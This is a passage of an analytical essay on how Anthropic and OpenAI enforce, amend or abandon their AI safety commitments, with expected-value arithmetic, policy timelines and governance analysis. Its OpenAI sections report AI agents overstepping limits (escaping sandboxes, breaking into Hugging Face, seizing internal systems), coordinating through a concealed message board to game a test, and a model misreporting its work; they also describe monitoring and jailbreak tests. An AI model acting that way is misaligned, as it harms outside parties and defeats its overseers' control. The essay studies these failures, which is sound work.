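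A commenter on an online forum later put illustrative numbers on this. Suppose advanced AI turns out well 80 per cent of the time if Anthropic builds it and 60 per cent of the time if a competitor does. Stopping then looks like a bad bet. Even if Anthropic has only a one-in-three chance of getting there first, continuing gives

(1/3) × 0.8 + (2/3) × 0.6 ≈ 0.67,

which is better than 0.6.

This assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make everybody else hurry. If it does, and the haste lowers both chances by ten percentage points, continuing gives

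(1/3) × 0.7 + (2/3) × 0.5 ≈ 0.57,

and the lone pause is better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", although he thinks the company's influence on safety has been worth it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either effect. The people who make the judgement for Anthropic would also lose a great deal of money if it came out in favour of stopping.

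Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it already had competitors and anyone could foresee that some of them might be careless. It may have hoped that governments would soon impose similar rules on everybody, in which case it learned something when they did not. But its experience also fits Kydland and Prescott's account of time inconsistency. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's hires joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. If the promise to pause was one of those practices, the company had already received part of the promise's benefit by 2026, while the burden of keeping it was still to come.

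### A trigger too expensive to admit

Anthropic's second argument is that a company will be reluctant to declare a trigger met if it would lose a lot by doing so. Suppose a developer is 40 per cent sure that its model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If the model has crossed it and the developer stays silent, the developer loses 20 through an accident or a scandal, so its expected loss from silence is 0.4 × 20 = 8. It will declare the threshold crossed if it would lose 5 by doing so, but not if it would lose 50.

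| Cost of declaring | How sure the developer must be before it declares | What it does at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 per cent | Declares |
| 15 | 75 per cent | Stays silent |
| 50 | It never declares | Stays silent |

With a cost of 50, the developer stays silent even if it is certain, because it has only 20 to lose. A strict rule can therefore produce less caution than a mild one. This can happen without anyone lying, because people can come to believe the assessment that suits them, as some did in the experiments on conflicts of interest.

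Anthropic's record gives the argument some support. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, the company announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of junior AI researchers. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish a document arguing that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic accepted that consequence without waiting to be sure, and published a report on the risk of sabotage.

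But lowering the cost of declaring is only one remedy. The developer in the example would also declare at a cost of 50 if it had more than 125 to lose by staying silent, for instance because of a heavy fine. Or someone who doesn't pay for the pause could decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, as a data monitoring committee does in a clinical trial. Both of these remedies keep the pause, while Anthropic's makes an honest finding more likely by reducing the finding's consequences.

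If the prospect of a pause distorts findings of fact, as Anthropic argues, outsiders also have reason to doubt every finding the company made while its promise was in force.

### Had Anthropic ever been bound?

Critics of version 3.0 complain that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding, and that people supported or joined the company on that understanding. There is good evidence for the first claim. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in his essay *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right* that campaigners should press AI companies for policies like this one, because such policies would commit a company to stopping under stated conditions.

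Anthropic used similar language itself. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without sufficient safeguards. Version 3.0 described the old commitment as one that took no account of what other developers did. That description made the commitment sound stricter than it was, given the escape clause of October 2024, but it shows how the company understood its own promise.

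The written policy always allowed amendment, as careful readers knew, but this doesn't settle what people could reasonably expect. A borrower who may renegotiate a loan still misleads the lender if he plans from the start to do so when the first payment is due. Nobody has shown that Anthropic planned from the start to amend its promise once the policy required a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies before he joined Anthropic, has defended the new version. He had hoped that if many companies adopted a safeguard voluntarily, governments would find it easier to require it of everyone, and the commitments did not have to be ironclad for that to happen. His reply shows that a policy can be useful without binding anyone. It is a weaker answer to people who relied on the promise to pause, since they cared about what Anthropic would do if governments failed to act.

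The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, gave the rewrite a mixed verdict, which the text supports. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must regularly explain itself and admit when it considers its models dangerous, which it had never promised before. But an unfavourable report has no automatic consequence. Some critics therefore see the new duties as ways to gather information about a danger while continuing towards it.

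### Honest corrections and convenient ones

Anthropic kept amending the policy after February. Its changes do not all point in the same direction.

| Version | Change | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Broader escape clause, longer interval between tests, arguments in place of fixed tests | Freer |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for weapons development, and two thresholds for AI research instead of one | More constrained |
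| 2.2, May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the security standard | Freer |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause, but regular Risk Reports | Freer to build, with more to disclose |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research, and a statement that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit | Largely unchanged, by its own account |
| 3.2, April 2026 | More powers for the Trust | More constrained |
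| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |

By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Amendments had added thresholds and strengthened the Trust, which a company that only wanted to escape its rules would be unlikely to do. But the amendments that tightened the rules mostly concerned dangers that were still some way off, or who receives information. The two that most clearly loosened the rules concerned a standard that was about to apply and a promise that might soon have become expensive to keep.

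Even a clarification can move a threshold. In version 3.0 of the policy, a model crossed the threshold for AI research if it could compress two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate at which AI itself improves, which is harder. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would then mean an 81-fold gain (9²) in a year.

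Outsiders could soon compare this definition with evidence. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast (1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the ninefold example, that range means a gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold in a year. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already.

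The same estimate can support the opposite finding, so someone with an interest in either answer could defend it without disputing the numbers. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would have been 1.2. Progress is then 2/1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which falls short of double. But researchers were already getting some help from AI in the earlier period, so the true baseline may be lower than 1.2 and the ratio higher. Anthropic's definition also counts a doubling that the company expects but has not yet seen.

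In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. By then Anthropic had removed most of the burden that came with declaring a threshold crossed, but the two organisations still interpreted the evidence differently.

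Readers cannot easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to the RSP.

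### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced it was pausing some of its work. Its shares had been trading on the Nasdaq for 11 days. Amodei described several measures in his essay, and press reports tended to merge them into one six-week delay.

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that these were not yet good enough for more capable models.
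- It had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.
- It had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend.
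- It will wait 14 days after it finishes training each new frontier model before its researchers may use that model to develop more capable successors.

The RSP did not compel the pretraining delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph in which Amodei attributes the delay to a recent decision to require a higher standard and adds that no incident prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it has published no score or test that would settle whether that progress is enough.

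The 14-day wait looks more like a rule. It has a fixed length and applies to each new frontier model, so a breach would be easier to define, and Anthropic would face the same modest temptation repeatedly. Reputation works best under those conditions. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches notes that safety work is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

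### How much did it cost?

If Anthropic gave up something valuable when no rule required it to, that would support McCallum's view that some decision-makers resist temptation without a commitment device. The evidence would be stronger if the sacrifice were larger.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees. In his group's model of AI progress, the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office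 work by about four. These figures depend on a speculative model, but they suggest that the less conspicuous 14-day wait matters more than the pretraining delay.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related problems, and was about to move more than 100 others from the teams that build models. This is expensive, but some of the spending also serves the company's commercial interest, because security work helps protect its most valuable asset, the model weights, from theft.

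The share price rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. Investors did not regard the announcement as a disaster, but the rise is weak evidence of how much the pause cost. Tech Trenches reports that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Anthropic had also disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, so attentive investors already knew about the delay. The same post notes that Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic lost little current revenue by delaying a model that did not yet exist.

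A simple calculation shows how much an outsider should learn from this. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that Anthropic would pause even at great cost and that it would pause only when pausing is cheap. A company of the first kind would have announced a delay like this one with probability 0.9, and a company of the second kind with probability 0.6. Her confidence that Anthropic is the first kind should rise from 50 per cent to

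0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 60 per cent.

If the pause had been so expensive that a company of the second kind would have chosen it only one time in ten, her confidence would have risen to 90 per cent.

An earlier delay may be better evidence. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If he is right, this was the larger sacrifice, though it received much less publicity. The promise to pause was no longer in force for most of that time.

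Outsiders also have to take the November dates largely on trust. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. The prospectus is further evidence that some delay took place, because a company that misleads investors risks being sued. That risk discourages Anthropic from lying about the pause, but Anthropic can still end the pause whenever it likes.

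Amodei's essay contains one promise that goes further than the 2023 RSP, because it covers all of the company's models and has no escape clause. He believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says he sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would reach that conclusion and then act on it. The new promise takes effect only if people who own shares in the company change their minds, whereas the 2023 promise depended on what Anthropic's models could do, which outsiders could at least try to measure.

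## OpenAI's procedures for stopping and releasing models, 2025 to 2026

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, OpenAI still had a similar rule in its safety framework. That summer, OpenAI had to decide what the rule required.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three dangerous abilities of its models: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. The framework sets two thresholds for each. A model at the lower threshold, High, makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the higher threshold, Critical, creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. Until it has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development".

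### From test results to the chief executive

Four groups take part in a decision to release a model.

1. Evaluators run automated tests and report the results. OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that suggest a model has crossed a threshold, but the scores do not settle the question. The evaluators cannot stop a release.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can ask for more tests and recommend against release.
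3. The chief executive, or somebody he designates, makes the final decision. He can accept whatever risk remains, and he can decide without the SAG.
4. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the board can review the decision and demand information. The board can reverse it.

The SAG resembles the safety officer to whom the managers in the first example might delegate a launch decision, but it lacks that officer's independence. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster" and expects its recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The main protection the SAG offers is the record it leaves. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so a chief executive who overruled the group would have some trouble hiding it from staff.

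As with safeguards, the SAG recommends changes to the framework and the chief executive decides on them, so one person can accept a weak safeguard or change the rule that requires a strong one. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed which actions OpenAI's wording requires and which it only encourages or allows. They concluded, in the words of their title, that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. OpenAI does require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but its own leadership decides what is sufficient.

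OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause when the framework came out. The clause is narrower than the one Anthropic adopted in October 2024, which applied as soon as a competitor was about to cross a dangerous threshold. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the competitor has already crossed such a threshold. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

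The last of these conditions requires little. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 out of 100 attempts at misuse and the competitor's stopped 40, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 41 and still meet the condition. The condition about overall risk is much stricter, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that one.

### What the attorneys general added

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) at first made recommendations. In 2024, OpenAI made it an independent board committee with authority, alongside the full board, to delay a release (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the retired general Paul Nakasone, the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, the only director who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 and kept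 his seat. Altman left the committee in 2024, and many saw this as making it more independent, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025).

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain, requires the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide about safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is now a committee of the nonprofit's board and can require the company to reduce a risk or hold back a model. The nonprofit also appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.

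The agreements partly address McCallum's objection that whoever delegates a decision can take it back. The board that created the SSC could presumably have abolished it by a vote, but doing so now would break a commitment to two state governments.

But mostly the same people sit on both boards. In early September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also serve on the corporation's board, although he can attend its meetings. Any other director might discuss the revenue from a launch as a director of the corporation and vote on the same day on whether the nonprofit should stop it. The agreements require annual training on the two sets of duties. They also gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to have a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

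Ten months into that year, OpenAI had not named one. It had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website.

The SSC also has little capacity to gather its own information. Its members are part-time, company executives brief them on the safety tests, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help oversee the company. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority over releases, but the executives who want to release a model probably have much of the real authority.

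### Two requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether his committee, the SSC, had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The following spring he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain recounts that he said the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay", that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

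This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power, but outsiders do not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The company's lack of resistance means very little if the delay was three days for a model that was not ready anyway, and much more if it was two months while a competitor was launching.

OpenAI has not published the board resolution that defines the SSC's authority or explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. If the company treats a decision as ordinary research, the committee may never see it.

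### Ten weeks of warnings

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The test used agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from one another. Most of the activity came from an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

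OpenAI had turned off many of its product safeguards because a test cannot measure what a model is able to do if the model refuses to try. The framework requires evaluators to use a version that almost never refuses. The procedure for deciding whether a release is safe therefore involved running a model in a more dangerous state than any customer would see.

OpenAI gives the following sequence in its technical report on the incident.

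| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service | Did not yet notice |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw this, and saw an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | Staff on call investigated an alert, traced it to the test and advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
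| 4 July | Crashed the shared service | The next day, found that agents had taken control of the service and took it offline to rebuild it |
| 7–8 July | Returned to the internet | Restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | – | Contacted Hugging Face, which had disclosed the attack, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research network | Investigated a new alert, connected it to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

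Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They were mainly looking for a way to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Some agents refused to join the attack. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded agents during training for getting around restrictions, which may have encouraged the behaviour.

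### Why nobody stopped the test

The incident could happen without anyone at OpenAI breaking a rule. The company later promised clearer rules on when employees should escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. Before the incident, an employee who saw agents exchanging messages had no clear trigger to apply, so the procedure failed at the first of the five points where a promise can fail.

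Information also got lost along the way. The staff on call on 27 June knew that the agents were using a message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling the crash apparently did not, so they fixed a damaged service without realising that the agents had been cooperating through it. Suppose a warning has to pass from the team that notices something to the security staff, then to a research manager, and then to somebody who can stop the test. If each of these three steps preserves its meaning 70 per cent of the time, the warning arrives intact only

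0.7³ ≈ 34 per cent

of the time. Letting the first team stop the test would avoid that loss, but it would also cause more needless stops.

The staff on call may have had no personal stake in the test. But they would probably have had to justify an interruption to colleagues waiting for results, whereas they could let the test run without justifying it.

OpenAI has since reversed that burden for the most severe alerts. Responders are now supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, an engineer who thought an alert had a 20 per cent chance of being serious could reasonably have let the test continue. Under the new rule she has to pause it, because an 80 per cent chance of a false alarm does not establish that the alert is false. The rule's effect depends heavily on which alerts count as severe, and in August OpenAI was still working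 out its levels of severity. If most pauses turn out to be unnecessary, researchers will have a good reason to ask for a narrower definition.

OpenAI already had AI monitors that could have caught the agents. They read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, and look for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI had not applied them to these tests. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the prototype could do.

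The Tribune reports that, in a later simulation, the expanded monitoring would have warned the security team more than 30 hours before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors. The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed, so roughly a sixth of the total is for monitoring. That is a substantial expense for the company to sustain when nothing seems to be going wrong.

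One rule in the framework might have applied even before the incident. OpenAI required strong safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour if the model was rated High in cybersecurity, as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, was. The safeguards had to be in place before "large-scale internal deployment", but OpenAI had not defined that phrase, so its staff could run a test with about 1,200 agents without treating it as a deployment. In the same entry, the company had warned that a model able to bypass sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its efforts to control every other risk.

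Outsiders have little independent evidence about the missed warnings. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period starts with the restart, so it excludes the sightings in May, the advice of 27 June and the crash. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing those itself. When it announced the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the SSC would oversee its review, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

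Accounts also differ on who now looks out for such warnings. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI denied this and said the leaders for each kind of risk all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject. The message board was a problem of both network security and model behaviour, so someone has to consider the two together, which OpenAI failed to do in June.

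### Astra: a standard written after the model

Astra, OpenAI's next major model, had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had come to the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

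OpenAI had no ready-made safeguards for Critical models. In April 2025 it had listed examples of safeguards for High models but put off doing so for Critical ones, writing that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had also said it would review the framework at least once a year. By September 2026, the latest version was 17 months old.

OpenAI therefore worked out the safeguards while it already had the model. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for success, for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach Critical, and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. It began releasing the model two days later, initially reserving the most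 advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

OpenAI broke its rule if the rule is read strictly, because it continued smaller-scale work on Astra in August and restarted the large run without publishing a standard for Critical models. OpenAI also requires extra safeguards for a model that it only forecasts will reach Critical, so it could not wait for a final verdict before acting.

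OpenAI has a reasonable defence, however. The duty to halt development covers models that have reached the Critical level, and in early August the company only suspected that Astra had. The duty ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the rule does not require the company to publish them or add them to the framework first.

Even if OpenAI complied with the wording, it lost most of the benefit of setting a standard in advance. When it decided what would be enough for a Critical model, it already knew what Astra could do and what it would lose by delaying longer. It was like a drug company choosing a trial's primary outcome after seeing the results. Not For Private Gain similarly complains that OpenAI improvised the safeguards when it needed them.

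The results OpenAI published show the difficulty. In tests where people or programs try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, somebody who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59 per cent.

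This overstates the danger, because OpenAI has defences besides refusals, such as software that detects misuse and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. But OpenAI had not published a pass mark beforehand, so readers cannot tell whether 91.5 per cent was good enough.

A more reassuring result came from a test OpenAI built from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, with bait to reveal whether a model tried to break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never tried.

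OpenAI's announcement of 7 August also counts against Anthropic's argument that companies will hesitate to declare a threshold crossed when doing so would hurt them. OpenAI disclosed its suspicion within a day, before it had the safeguards ready, even though its framework could require a halt. Its formal declaration on 1 September is weaker evidence, because by then it had also concluded that it could release the model. OpenAI did not mention the SSC in either announcement, so the public does not know what part the committee played.

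### The pause in September and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September another OpenAI model reached the internet from an environment that the company had meant to isolate. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a staff member began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came more than 11 days after the agents returned to the internet.

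OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. It has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests involving models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the version it had released that month. The September pause is important because OpenAI's own monitors prompted it and because it happened during research, where warnings in May and June had not led to a stop.

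During the pause, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users accurately what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off with laziness: an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use, but one that keeps going will sometimes go further than the user allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also been unusually persistent, and carried on with tasks that may have had no solution.

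This decision is some evidence that the release procedure can stop a finished model. It is hard to say how strong the evidence is, because OpenAI may have given up little by stopping this one. The company was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and business customers do not want an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it did. Jain called the company's bar "extremely high" but gave no score that a later model would have to reach.

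### Did OpenAI stop only because people were watching?

These events can be interpreted in two ways. One is that OpenAI's procedures worked at release, when somebody had to approve each model, but failed during research, which required no such approval. The other is that the company stopped only after Hugging Face had publicly embarrassed it.

| What OpenAI stopped or delayed | Immediate reason | Stage | After the attack became public? |
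|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, at the SSC's request | Not disclosed | Release | No |
| Hacking tests, 20 July | An alert, then a link to the attack | Research | Yes |
| Some work on Astra, from 7 August | Test results | Research | Yes |
| Training of models for deployment, two weeks in the summer | The attack and Astra's abilities | Research | Yes |
| Training of the most advanced models, September | An alert from its monitors | Research | Yes |
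| GPT-6.1 Astra | Test results | Release | Yes |

Events in the research stage strongly support the second reading. OpenAI's employees saw worrying behaviour in May, June and early July, and the company kept testing or soon resumed. Every substantial research stop on this list came after 16 July. But the SSC made its two requests before the attack and, as far as anyone knows, without public pressure, which favours the first reading.

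The first reading also explains why the same company could be careful about releases and careless in research. A release requires somebody's approval, whereas research continues until somebody stops it. An honest employee who is unsure what a warning means will therefore delay a release but let an experiment run.

However, OpenAI chose to have no approval step in research. Its framework allowed it to review a model during development if it expected severe risks, and it had monitors that it did not use. OpenAI carefully guarded the stage that customers and regulators can see but neglected research, which is hidden from them, much as the second reading predicts.

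Commercial pressure does not clearly favour either reading. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its summer pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough not to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI could lose customers by delaying, but a second attack just before a share sale might have harmed it far more. In the reputation model's terms, trust was unusually valuable that summer and detection unusually likely, so even a company with no particular concern for safety could have found it worthwhile to pause.

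The most likely explanation combines the two readings. Public embarrassment pushed OpenAI into monitoring its research and giving staff a rule for stopping it, and in September those procedures worked without new outside pressure. It is uncertain how long they will last, because the September pause came only two months after the attack, while journalists and state investigators were still examining the company. A long pause in an important training run, when few outsiders are paying attention, would be much better evidence that the procedures will last.

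OpenAI could make such a pause more likely by writing its new practices into the framework. On 18 August the company said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In early September the April 2025 version was still in force, and it did not mention the power to halt a release that the restructuring agreements give the SSC. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, does not replace that version.

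The April 2025 version does not specify Critical safeguards for biological weapons or AI research, just as it did not for cybersecurity. If OpenAI writes them before it has a model at the Critical level, it will decide how much safety is enough without knowing which product the decision will delay.

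## Outside enforcement of AI developers' rules: contracts, statutes and inspectors

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own safety frameworks, judged whether they had complied, and could amend the text when it became inconvenient. Since 2023, outsiders have taken over part of that work: Microsoft through a contract with OpenAI, several governments through laws, and evaluators who have begun to work inside both companies. Each is worth comparing with what AI companies do when nobody enforces their promises.

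### Promises without an enforcer

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed the following year. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed that the answer was yes.

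OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent (25 out of 30 points), and the average was 53 per cent. Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A company that guards its weights well may prefer not to describe how, and some of the 11 hardly develop models. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The scores could also be too high, because the researchers relied on companies' descriptions of themselves. The White House had not set up a way to check compliance, and the scores show that 17 months after the first companies signed, outsiders could not verify about half of what the companies had promised.

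A promise made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 was much easier to check. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Of the 20 companies that signed, METR counted 12 with published frameworks by the end of 2025. So eight companies failed to keep even a promise to publish a document by a set date, and none of them was penalized.

### A partner who would lose money

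Microsoft's licence covered OpenAI's technology only up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built AGI. Whatever came after that lay outside the licence and the companies' other commercial terms, so Microsoft had a strong reason to watch the board's decision closely. OpenAI presented this as protection for its mission, since no investor would own a technology intended for everybody.

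The clause also gave both companies a large stake in whether AGI was found to have arrived. OpenAI would gain by declaring it early, because it could then keep its best models to itself, and Microsoft would gain by denying it. OpenAI's definition of AGI was broad enough that each company could sincerely reach the conclusion that favored it. In 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also privately agreed on a financial test, which required systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. Profit is less open to dispute than intelligence, but the test revealed little about a model's abilities and nothing about its safety.

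When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Microsoft that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed that AGI existed. Press reports put the share at 20 per cent. At that rate, confirmation would have saved OpenAI $8 billion a year on annual revenue of $40 billion, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to its directors. The panel resembled the data monitoring committee in a clinical trial, although the announcement did not include its members' names or the evidence they would need.

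The companies revised the deal again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of what its technology achieves. This removed most of what OpenAI could gain from a declaration, and so most of the reason for a panel. No ruling by the panel has become public.

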